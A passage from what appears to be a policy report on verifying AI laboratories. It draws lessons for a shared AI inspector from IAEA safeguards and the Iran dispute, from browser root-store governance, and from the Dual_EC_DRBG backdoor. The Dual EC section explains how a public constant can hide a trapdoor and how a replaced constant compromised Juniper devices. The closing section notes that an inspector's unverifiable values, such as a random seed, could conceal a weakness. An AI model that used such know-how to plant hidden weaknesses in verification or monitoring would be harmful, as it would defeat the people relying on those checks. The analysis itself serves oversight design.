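Rockwood argues that the Agency had this authority all along and did not acquire it after 1991. Her main evidence is the word "all" and how it got into the text. During the negotiations, South Africa proposed limiting inspections to the material a state had reported, and the committee rejected the proposal. Twenty years later, South Africa's own declaration became the first test of completeness. The agreement also allows special inspections, which can go beyond the routine places if the information a state provides is not enough. This power would have little use if inspectors could look only at what a state had declared.

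Under the general law of treaties, what the parties later agree and do also counts towards what a text means. The Board and General Conference decisions of 1991 to 1993 all support the broad reading and predate any proposal for an Additional Protocol. Rockwood infers that the duty to check for completeness cannot have come from the Protocol.

Critics ask why, if the Agency already had the authority, states had to negotiate a Protocol at all. Rockwood answers that the agreements gave the Agency the task but few means of carrying it out. Special inspections are rare and confrontational, while the Protocol routinely gives inspectors wider access. She concedes to other critics that nobody can prove the absence of something, but points out that the Agency can search for indications and draw conclusions from not finding any. It did so in 2003, when it correctly reported no sign that Iraq had restarted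 its weapons programme. Some states accept that the Agency may follow up indications of undeclared activity but deny that it may go looking for them. Rockwood considers that argument disingenuous, because someone who does not look is unlikely to find anything.

On method, she argues that the Secretariat was doing what it had been told. From 2006 the General Conference had urged it in resolutions to make safeguards more effective and efficient through State-level approaches.

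### The case against it

The critics' first complaint is that the Secretariat did not seek the Board's approval for the State-level concept. In 1997 it had brought the Additional Protocol to the Board because the protocol plainly exceeded the Agency's mandate, but it considered the State-level concept to be within that mandate. According to Hibbs, the Secretariat held that it alone should make policy on carrying out safeguards, and it relied partly on the Board having taken note of the 2002 framework. The weakness of this position is that the Secretariat was judging whether its own change was large enough to need anyone's consent.

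The second complaint is that judgements became subjective. The old criteria set the same goals for the same type of facility everywhere. Under the State-level concept, the Secretariat adjusts its objectives to six factors that differ between states. Some, such as the type of agreement in force, are matters of record, but others, such as the nature of the state's cooperation and the Agency's experience with it, leave room for opinion. The Secretariat also uses information from third parties, including other governments, which may have their own reasons for supplying it. Russia feared that its rivals could steer the inspectors in this way, and several states worried about politically motivated conclusions.

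Russia also complained of double standards. The Board had found Iran in breach for failing to report its activities but made no such finding in 2005 about South Korea, where scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. Hibbs notes that some Western experts agree in principle, though many consider South Korea's lapses minor compared with Iran's. He also notes that the case has little to do with the State-level concept. In his 2014 address he added that Russia had itself supplied third-party information, for example about South Africa's weapons programme in the early 1990s.

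The third complaint is that the concept could indirectly impose the Additional Protocol on states that have not signed it. If the Secretariat could demand from any state the kind of information and access that the Protocol provides, a state's decision not to sign would have no effect. The supplementary document contained an assurance that this would not happen.

Finally, a few states deny that the decisions of 1991 to 1993 settled anything. They argue that these decisions concerned particular countries, and that a chairman's summary is not a formal decision. Rockwood replies that all comprehensive agreements have the same substantive terms, and that the Board has used chairman's summaries even in non-compliance cases, including Iraq's and Romania's.

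Rockwood's reading of the agreements is the stronger one. The drafting history is hard to explain away, and Russia conceded much of the point in its 2014 proposals. In one of them, it accepted that the Secretariat may examine signs of undeclared work even in a state without an Additional Protocol in force. If the state failed to cooperate, Russia wanted the Secretariat to take the matter to the Board instead of stepping up its inspections. By then the disagreement was mostly about who chooses the method and who decides what happens next.

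On that question the critics have a stronger case, since taking note of a method does not authorise it. The assurances they were given have the same weakness. The Russian delegate argued in 2014 that it was not enough to record a principle in a document the Board had merely taken note of. A later Director General could presumably drop such an assurance as easily as the Secretariat had adopted the method. But if the Board had to approve every method, its members, which include states that the Agency inspects, could delay or weaken a method that might catch them.

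The charge of subjectivity is harder to judge from outside. Hibbs and colleagues wrote their paper as part of a dialogue between Russian and American experts, and Rockwood was one of them. They found that the 2013 and 2014 reports do not explain in detail how the groups that assess each state avoid bias. They also pointed out that the Secretariat still states its performance at declared facilities as a probability of detecting a diversion within a given time, and asked what the equivalent is for undeclared activities. The inspected states know roughly where t is in the formula for the material they declare, but not for the material they are suspected of hiding.

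### A deadline in the small print

The Agency changed another rule after Iraq, this time through subsidiary arrangements, the documents it agrees separately with each state to set the working details of safeguards. One provision, Code 3.1, sets when a state must hand over the design of a new nuclear facility. The original deadline was 180 days before nuclear material first entered the building. Under the modified Code 3.1, the state must report as soon as it decides to build.

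Under the old version, a state could spend years building an enrichment plant without reporting it and still be in compliance, while under the new one it is in breach from the start. Here the Agency needed each state's consent, and Iran gave it in 2003. In 2007 Iran announced that it was suspending the modified version and going back to the old deadline. The Agency holds that neither side can change subsidiary arrangements on its own and that the agreement has no provision for suspending them. So when Iran disclosed a half-built enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, it had broken the rules as the Agency read them, but not as Iran did.

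The disagreement continues. A summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board resolution of 12 June 2025, lists modified Code 3.1 among the obligations Iran was not meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany repeated the charge in November 2026, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

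### Iran: what the inspectors reported and what the governments decided

In the dispute with Iran, the Secretariat reported facts and gaps in its knowledge, and the governments on the Board drew the legal conclusions.

The Secretariat's oldest complaint is that its inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared places in Iran, and that Iran did not credibly explain them. This finding depends on the broad reading of the agreement, because before 1991 the Agency did not look for undeclared material away from declared facilities. Rockwood, naming Iran, predicted in 2014 that the critics' reading would let a state without an Additional Protocol block such an investigation.

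The later complaint is that the Secretariat can no longer see what is happening at some of Iran's nuclear sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined on 22 June, after which the Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports the Secretariat's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It is unclear how much of it survived. On 1 September 2026 the Secretariat reported that it could not verify the status of the sites closed to it or the material there. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) published what it described as the text of the next report,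 of 13 November, and stressed that an inability to verify does not prove that Iran diverted anything.

The governments on the Board voted first on the older complaint, Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material. On 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli attack, they found that these failures constituted "non-compliance". The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, which passed with 19 votes in favour, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 states abstained and two did not vote.

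On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The Director General replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement when the Board passed another resolution on 20 November (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board demanded access again but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026).

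It took that step on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and Iran, Russia and China declared that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran's practical objection has some force, because a state can hardly be expected to open sites that may be bombed again, and one of its opponents on the Board bombed them. The objection does not explain why Iran has also withheld written information about its uranium, although Iran may fear that the information would help its enemies choose targets.

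The Security Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China have vetoes. In 2006 the same kind of report led the Council to demand that Iran halt some of its nuclear work, and then to impose several rounds of sanctions.

### How much power the rereading gave

What counted as compliance changed even though nobody changed any code or the text of the model agreement. A state that had accounted for all the nuclear material it declared was in good standing under the practice of 1990, but might not have been under that of 1993. Judged by the four conditions under which control over updates becomes power over the inspected parties, the Secretariat had real but limited power.

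A finding did not automatically lead to consequences. Fifteen months passed between the Board's finding against Iran and its report to the Security Council, and both steps needed a vote by governments that were free to reject the Secretariat's account. If a shared AI inspector's finding of a violation triggered sanctions directly, whoever interpreted its rules would have much more power than the Secretariat has.

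The Secretariat openly announced the State-level concept in its yearly reports, but it described the concept in detail only after a Russian protest, eight years after the label first appeared. Member states still cannot see how the Secretariat weighs the evidence in a particular case.

The Secretariat and the Board shared control unevenly. The Secretariat designed the new method, decided that it needed no approval and put it to use. The Board kept the power to decide how to respond to the results. It could also have rejected the method at any time, but a state that disliked the method needed a majority to stop it, and without one the Secretariat could continue.

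States may withdraw from the treaty, but Iran has not. It tried to leave the inspections while remaining a party, and the resulting uncertainty about its uranium gave the Board grounds for three more resolutions.

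## Keeping the list of who is trusted: browser makers and web certificate authorities

Each browser maker keeps a list of the organisations it trusts to certify websites. If it removes one, its browser stops accepting that organisation's new certificates. Browser makers can do this without a vote by governments. When the IAEA's Secretariat changed what its inspectors looked for, governments still had to vote before a state faced any consequences. A shared inspector has reference lists too, and whoever maintains them could have power similar to a browser maker's.

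### How a browser checks a website

A browser that connects to a bank has to establish that the bank is really at the other end. The bank therefore obtains a certificate, a small file that ties its web address to its public key. A certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the address, and signs it with the authority's own private key. When someone visits the site, the browser takes these steps:

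1. It receives the bank's certificate, usually with another certificate for the intermediate key that the authority uses for everyday signing.
2. It checks that the intermediate key signed the bank's certificate and that the authority's root key signed the intermediate one.
3. It looks for the root certificate on a list that the browser's maker supplies, known as the root store.
4. If the root is there, the page opens. If not, the browser shows a full-page warning.

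A root certificate is signed only by itself, so somebody has to decide whether to trust it. That decision affects far more people than the authority's customers, because any authority on the trusted list can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 an Iranian hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and forged certificates for many major sites. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of each other, according to Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*.

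Four teams, known as root programs, keep the lists that matter most. They belong to Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, counts about 200 major certificate issuers below them. Some issuers are governments. In 2023 the Dutch, Saudi, Swedish, Swiss and Thai national authorities appeared on Microsoft's list but not on Apple's or Mozilla's.

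A change to a list reaches users as a software update. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Google revises Chrome's list about once a quarter, or sooner in an emergency, and users get the new version without doing anything. In the formula for a verdict, this changes r. The website's certificate stays the same, but the browser now rejects it.

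### Shared rules and each company's own

Certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, an association founded in 2005. In 2023, 55 authorities and 11 browser makers had a vote. A proposal passes only with the support of two-thirds of the voting authorities and a majority of the browser makers, so either side can block it. The Forum's main product is the Baseline Requirements, which came into force in 2012. They set rules for authorities, including how they check applicants, protect their keys and revoke faulty certificates.

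Any authority that wants its website certificates to work in Chrome has to follow these rules. In its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google acknowledges that "No single organization, including Google, has the authority to grant exceptions" to them. But this only stops Google from relaxing the shared rules. It can add stricter ones of its own, and the February 2026 policy contains several:

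- From 15 September 2027, each owner may have at most two roots on the list.
- Google removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, in stages that began with the oldest keys in April 2026.
- From 15 March 2027, authorities must be able to issue and renew certificates automatically.
- An authority that is about to change hands must tell Google at least 30 days in advance and may not assume that the buyer will inherit its place.

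Authorities plan around these rules. DigiCert, a large American authority, plans to move new certificates under all its brands to newer roots on 12 November 2026, because only two of its roots will remain on Chrome's list. Let's Encrypt has planned the next generations of its roots to fit Google's timetable for replacing old ones, according to its *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony* (2025). Mozilla also removes website roots after 15 years, according to its page *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

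Google adds and removes root certificates "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion", and its policy has no section on appeals. It also decides case by case how to respond to violations. If Google overlooks an authority's violation, the effect is close to granting an exception, which nobody is allowed to do.

### Authorities that lost their place

In 2015 Symantec was the largest certificate authority and had issued over 30 per cent of all valid certificates. That September, Google discovered that Thawte, a Symantec subsidiary, had issued a certificate for google.com during a test. Google later claimed that Symantec's authorities had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates over the years, while Symantec admitted to 127. In July 2017 Google published a plan to stop accepting Symantec's certificates. Because so many sites used them, Google spread the change over several versions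 of Chrome, each of which rejected more of them. No outside body ruled on which figure was closer to correct. Google acted on its own view, and it was also the injured party in the first incident.

On 27 June 2024, Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* announced on Google's behalf that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a commercial authority. He listed nine kinds of failing and gave 36 numbered examples, including late incident reports, broken commitments and violations, some wilful, of the Baseline Requirements. Google had found two reports from Entrust on its plans for reform unconvincing, and it saw a pattern of failings that went back more than six years.

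Google first planned to act earlier in the autumn but moved the date to 12 November, which gave Entrust's customers 138 days' notice. Certificates already in the public logs by then stayed valid until they expired. The logs put a date on each certificate, so Chrome can tell old ones from new. Dickson left open the possibility that Entrust could regain Google's trust.

In 2025, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary got 63 days' notice before Chrome stopped trusting their new certificates by default. For both, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Website owners whose certificates named Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, as the issuer also had to find another authority.

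In 2026 Google also acted against roots without alleging that anyone had wrongly vouched for a website. Since 15 June, everything below a root on Chrome's list has had to serve only to identify websites. Google dropped three of DigiCert's roots under this rule on 1 July, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). On 10 July it notified Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority with seven intermediate certificates that broke the rule, though none of them had issued a website certificate.

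Google gave the Spanish company until the end of September. In *Firmaprofesional*, the company's public incident report, clopez (2026) admits that the company was invited to comment on drafts of the policy in 2024 and 2025 and did not reply. The company has now given up its place on the list and issues website certificates through DigiCert instead. The rule was meant to reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but it also left a smaller company dependent on a larger one.

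The failure at eMudhra, an Indian authority, was much more dangerous. In April 2025 its staff wrote a script to move newly generated keys between two brands of secure hardware. One line cut some of the keys down to numbers below 256, including one to the number 4, so anyone could find them by trying every possibility. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* (2026) reports that the certificates then passed two rounds of audits, and that eMudhra pointed out that the Baseline Requirements did not mandate testing the keys' strength.

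A researcher reported the flaw on 17 October 2026. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight affected certificates within hours, Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm*. The public logs showed no sign that anyone had used the keys to issue fake certificates, though the logs would not reveal every kind of misuse. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) makes the same caveat. If the companies had needed consent from two-thirds of the certificate authorities, the keys would probably have stayed usable for much longer.

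The browser makers then chose different terms for the rest of eMudhra's business. Google and Mozilla are letting its older certificates expire. Microsoft set 16 November as the date to remove all ten of the firm's remaining roots, and eMudhra said that Apple would stop accepting all its certificates on 30 November. The firm is leaving the business of issuing certificates for public websites.

### How long a certificate may last

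The two sides of the Forum disagreed most sharply over how long certificates should last. A short-lived certificate does less damage if its key leaks or the website changes owner, because it expires sooner. But short lifetimes also make website owners renew more often, and the authorities opposed them for that reason, because website owners are their customers.

In 2017 the Forum cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 825 days, with no votes against. In September 2019 Google proposed a limit of about 13 months. All seven browser makers that took part supported it, but only 35 per cent of the participating authorities did, so the proposal failed.

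Apple imposed the limit anyway, announcing in 2020 that its products would refuse new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Mozilla and Google soon did the same. The Forum's rules still allowed authorities to sell two-year certificates, but a website using a new one would not have worked on an iPhone. Apple broke no rule, since the Baseline Requirements set a minimum and any browser maker may ask for more.

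The Forum's voting record is therefore a misleading guide to who has power. Grindal and colleagues counted 11 ballots since 2013 that the authorities supported and the browser makers opposed, and only four that the browser makers supported and the authorities opposed. The 13-month limit was evidently one of those four, and it took effect without the authorities' consent. The authorities have no comparable way to put a rule into effect after losing a vote.

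In April 2025 the Forum itself voted for much shorter certificate lifetimes. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites The Register, reports limits of 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days by March 2029. Rivera, Nelson and Smith confirm the 47-day limit in *Upcoming PKI and Browser Root Store Changes* and date it to 15 March 2029. Website owners who now renew about once a year will then have to renew about eight times a year.

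The authorities may have changed their minds because automatic renewal had become common, or they may have concluded from what happened in 2020 that voting no would achieve little. The result doesn't show which, and the same doubt applies to votes in any body where one side can act alone if it loses.

### Why companies keep the lists and not states

Many specialists once expected governments to do this job. Mueller recounts that in 1994 the security expert Santosh Chokhani proposed a hierarchy for the United States with one national body at the top, and that in 1995 the state of Utah passed a law making a government agency the root authority. But the web grew faster than the legislation. Netscape, which made the leading early browser, shipped a version with a ready-made list of roots in September 1995. Commercial authorities found that they could manage their legal risks through contracts,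 without a special law.

People also had reason to distrust governments. In the same years the United States was trying to get access to private encryption keys, and some of the proposed laws on certificate authorities would have helped it. A certificate authority is meant to assure users that nobody is listening in, so a government that wanted to listen was a poor candidate for the role.

Grindal and colleagues argue that private companies have supplied a public good that states could not. Reliable identification benefits everyone on the web, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The web is global, but each state governs only its own territory, and rival states would not accept each other's authorities. Companies with a commercial interest in a safe web could agree on rules and enforce them. China insists on national control of the internet, yet most of the certificates Mueller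 found on sites with .cn addresses came from foreign authorities, especially American ones.

The results partly support the argument. Grindal and colleagues cite a study that found errors in more than 12 per cent of the certificates issued in 2012 but only 0.02 per cent in 2017. The reforms after DigiNotar were probably one cause of the decline. Another was Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates automatically and makes very few mistakes. It issued 61 per cent of the certificates in Grindal and colleagues' own 2023 sample.

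Their case is weaker on motives. They argue that browser makers do not take part in the certificate market and so gain nothing from unfair exclusions. But Google runs its own authority, Google Trust Services, which the paper lists as a supplier to the web companies Cloudflare and cPanel. When Google removes an authority from Chrome's list, it also removes a competitor. Google's published reasons do not suggest that it acted on this motive, but the authorities have only its judgement to rely on.

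Critics object to the lack of accountability. Mueller writes that the root programs have no formal authority over how certificate authorities work. Their power comes from controlling entry to the list. He compares the top of such a hierarchy to a sovereign, who decides whom the legal order includes and excludes. Users and website owners have no vote in the Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities are supposed to represent them.

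### Europe's attempt to bind the browser makers

The European Union tried to put part of this power under public control when it amended its regulation on electronic identification in 2024. Article 45 now requires browser makers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from authorities that national supervisors in the EU have approved, and to show users the identity of the site's owner.

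A companion article, 45a, allows a browser maker to take precautionary measures against a qualified certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a breach of security or a loss of integrity. It must report the measures to the European Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

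The EU had a reasonable complaint that a European certificate authority could meet every legal requirement at home and still lose its business through a browser maker's decision in California, with no court or regulator involved. Under Article 45a, a public body reviews the browser maker's reasons.

Mozilla, Google and several hundred security researchers objected to the text in the autumn of 2023, while it was still being negotiated. They feared that a government could use an authority under its control to issue false certificates and intercept traffic anywhere in the EU, and that browser makers would not be free to remove that authority. To address these fears, lawmakers stated in the preamble to the final text that the duty to recognise certificates does not affect browser makers' freedom to protect web traffic with the technology they consider best. It is unclear how this fits with the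 restrictions in Article 45a.

Browser makers could probably have blocked DigiNotar's or eMudhra's certificates under Article 45a, because the security failures were plain. Entrust would have been a harder case, since Google's complaint was about years of poor compliance, not a particular break-in. Google's reason for acting against Firmaprofesional, a rule about keeping different uses apart, would hardly have qualified as grounds for blocking it. The EU's approach therefore protects authorities best against removals meant to prevent a disaster rather than respond to one.

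### What limits the power of the list

Removal takes effect immediately because nobody has to approve or carry out the sanction. Visitors to a site with a new certificate from a removed authority see a warning, and the site's owner has to buy one from another authority. This fully meets one of the four conditions under which control over updates becomes power.

The browser makers, however, can hardly rely on secrecy. They publish their lists, and Google announces removals in a public forum. Authorities must publish reports on their own incidents, even minor ones, so outsiders can check Google's reasons against them. This publicity doesn't give a removed authority a right of appeal, but it makes an unfounded removal embarrassing for the browser maker.

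Fear of losing users also restrains browser makers. Grindal and colleagues point out that a browser that blocked too many websites would drive people to a rival. This explains why Google kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired and withdrew its trust in Symantec in stages. Browser makers are least restrained when removing small authorities, because doing so inconveniences few people.

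Users can get around a browser maker's list more easily than certificate authorities can. People can change browsers, and a company can install an extra root on its own computers, which Chrome will then accept. On iPhones, changing browsers doesn't change the list, because Apple doesn't allow Chrome to use Google's there. Installing extra roots can also be dangerous, as when the government of Kazakhstan made people install one that allowed it to spy on their communications. An authority that sells to the general public has no alternative to the browser makers' lists, because it can't ask everyone who visits its customers' websites to change their settings.

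Having several rival lists weakens each browser maker's power to admit an authority but strengthens its power to exclude one. No company can get a bad authority accepted everywhere, because the others can leave it off their lists. But a website owner doesn't know which browser a visitor will use and needs a certificate that works in all of them. An authority that is dropped from one major list therefore loses most of its value, even if it stays on the other three. For the same reason, Apple could set a time limit on certificates for the whole web in 2020.

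Suppose laboratories A and B each kept a reference list for their shared inspector, and a breach of either list counted as a violation. A could then tighten the rules for B without B's agreement, and vice versa.

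## Writing a weakness into the standard: Dual_EC_DRBG

A published reference value can conceal a weakness, unlike browser makers' published lists, which let a certificate authority see exactly which change hurts it. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the government's unclassified systems, published a random number generator that used two constants. The constants came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Anyone could read them, but whoever created them could have kept a way to predict the generator's output.

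### How a public constant can hide a secret

An encryption program needs random numbers for its keys. A computer gathers a little physical randomness and uses a fixed procedure, called a pseudorandom number generator, to turn it into a longer sequence of numbers. The generator holds a secret number called its state. In each round it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. The procedure is public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate the outputs that follow. If the program uses those outputs as keys, an eavesdropper who knows the state can read its traffic without breaking the encryption itself.

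Some outputs are not secret. Two computers that open a secure connection send each other random numbers in the clear, so a good generator must make it infeasible to work back from an output to the state. NIST's method, Dual_EC_DRBG or Dual EC for short, uses points on an elliptic curve for this. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from the result. The two constants, P and Q, are points of this kind. The generator uses Q to compute its output and P to compute its next state, and there is always some number d for which

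P = dQ.

Someone who knows d can use an output to calculate the next state and then the later outputs. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q, but a designer who makes one point by multiplying the other knows d from the start. Every such pair of constants has a d, so its existence proves nothing against the designer. The risk depends on whether anyone knows d, which testing the generator can't show. A designer can remove the doubt by deriving Q through a public random procedure.

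### From draft to withdrawal

The constants entered an international standard before they entered NIST's. In 2003, 19 of 24 voting countries approved a draft on random numbers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC, with the same constants. In 2005, ISO released a standard that included Dual EC.

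Emails made public in 2014 show that John Kelsey, one of the NIST standard's two listed authors, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said Q could also be generated in a neutral way, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door to the American committee that was drafting a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

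In early 2006 academic cryptographers found a separate fault, a bias in the output, but NIST published the standard anyway. In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow publicly warned a cryptography conference. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, note that the standard does not state how Q was derived. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) took the warning to a wider audience. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

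On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. A few days later NIST recommended against using Dual EC. In *NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation* (2015), NIST announced the final standard without Dual EC, nine years after the standard's first version.

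### What is known about the NSA's part

Kelsey has confirmed that the NSA supplied Dual EC. Its use as the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used software library from the security company RSA, is also documented. RSA's reason for this choice is disputed. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. Computerworld noted that the story relied on two sources who Reuters said were familiar with the contract.

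RSA "categorically" denied entering into a secret contract to build in a generator it knew was flawed, in a statement quoted by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. It also denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). Because these denials concern secrecy, knowledge and intention, they leave open whether RSA took money to make the generator the default.

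Nobody has published d, so the case that the NSA knew it rests on the leaked documents and the agency's conduct. Two experts who took part in an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), disagreed about that evidence. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm, though he found many process failures.

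Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, defended the agency in 2014. He said it had wanted Dual EC for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to use their own constants. He also said that nobody had shown the weakness to work in practice, but a team including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had done so in a paper posted the month before. They put constants whose d they knew into four software libraries and recovered the keys of secure web connections, in most configurations within about three hours on a small cluster.

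George's account also fits poorly with the certification rules, which did not accept other users' constants. A revision in March 2007 is harder to interpret. It made the weakness exploitable in cases where attacks had often failed before, but Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by some of the same researchers, presents its explanation for the change only as a theory. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state.

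### Juniper: someone else changes the constant

In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that unknown attackers had added code to the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which companies use to link their offices over encrypted connections. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney et al., 2016) traced one of the two resulting vulnerabilities to a new value of Q. This vulnerability allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt recorded traffic without accessing the device.

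According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), Juniper had built a generator based on Dual EC into these products before the attackers arrived. The second change came in 2012, so the altered constant stayed in place for about three years. The trade magazine CIO reported that Juniper's patch restored the earlier value of Q. The company disclosed little else, and it is not publicly known who made the change.

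Juniper's product already contained a meaningless-looking number that the attackers could replace with their own to gain access, so they did not have to design a weakness and get it past Juniper's engineers. A year earlier, Felten had judged that every suspected NSA trapdoor in NIST's standards would also expose users to criminals and foreign intelligence services, so none could be defended on the ground that only the NSA could use it. Juniper's case is slightly different, since the attackers installed their own constant instead of stealing the NSA's secret, but the result for users was much the same.

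### Why the objections failed

NIST had formal authority over its standard. The law required it to consult the NSA but not to obey it. Still, a 1989 memorandum between the two agencies let either take a disagreement to cabinet level, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto. The 2010 version dropped the clause but kept a joint review before anything became public.

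NIST's lack of expertise probably mattered more than the memorandum. When it adopted Dual EC, it had no elliptic curve specialist on its staff, and its cryptographers spent their limited time on the other generators. In an internal draft on Dual EC's security, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. Most of the people who understood them were at the NSA, which assured NIST that the bias needed no correction. NIST accepted this. The obvious correction, outputting fewer bits in each round, would also have made the back door impractical.

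An appendix to the standard explained how to generate other constants, but NIST recommended against doing so and certified only products that used the original ones. Companies need that certification to sell encryption to federal agencies, so they had a reason to keep the original constants. More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, though few may have used it. Certification was also poor evidence of quality. One certified version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on.

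Early adoption then became a reason not to change anything. The Defense Department was already using Dual EC, and companies had implemented the committee's version before NIST finished its own. The committee's drafts cost money to obtain, which kept many outside experts from reading them.

NIST also put the burden of proof on the objectors. One of its staff told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. By 2005 the objectors had shown that the algorithm could have a trapdoor, but they could never have proved that it did, because only someone who knows d can prove that anyone knows it.

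### Repairing trust, and going without it

The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, prefer open competitions and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST told the reviewers that it would now require every standard to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It had already published draft procedures for public comment in February 2014, and a year later NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its approaches, investments and processes in response. NIST must still consult the NSA and still depends on it, but the new rules make that dependence easier to see.

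Shutting the NSA out would also have a drawback. In the 1970s the agency made unexplained changes to the Data Encryption Standard, an early American cipher, and cryptographers suspected sabotage. Years later they discovered a new method of attack and found that the changes protected against it. The NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. Outsiders at the time could not tell the helpful changes from the harmful one.

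ISO faced a similar problem when it considered whether to standardize Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA had published in 2013 for small devices such as sensors. The agency's supporters argued that the ciphers ran well on weak hardware and that years of public analysis had found no practical attack. Delegates from several countries, including American allies, replied that the NSA had not explained its design choices well enough and that after Dual EC they could not take its word. ISO's cryptography experts dropped the ciphers in 2018. Nobody had found a back door, so it is unclear whether ISO kept out a hidden weakness or lost two useful ciphers.

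The same history now shapes arguments over post-quantum standards, meant to withstand future quantum computers. NIST chose the algorithms through an open international competition and published the first standards in 2024. From 2025, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, argued about whether secure web connections should be allowed to use one of the algorithms, ML-KEM, alone or only alongside an older method.

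Supporters of the stand-alone option say that it is simpler, that nobody would have to use it, and that suppliers need it to meet the NSA's requirements for national security systems. Opponents, Bernstein prominent among them, say that combining the new method with the older one adds little overhead and keeps traffic safe if someone breaks the new one. They also fear that purchasing rules will make the option a default, and Bernstein disputes that the working group reached the consensus its procedures require. Dual EC is a good precedent for the worry about purchasing but a weaker one for suspicion of ML-KEM itself, which many outside experts examined before NIST adopted it and in which nobody has shown a back door.

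### Constants in a shared inspector

Laboratories A and B can check some of their inspector's reference values themselves. Either can buy a chip and measure its speed, so they could discover a false speed among those values. Other values, like Q, have no meaning that anyone can check. The most obvious example is the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training examples.

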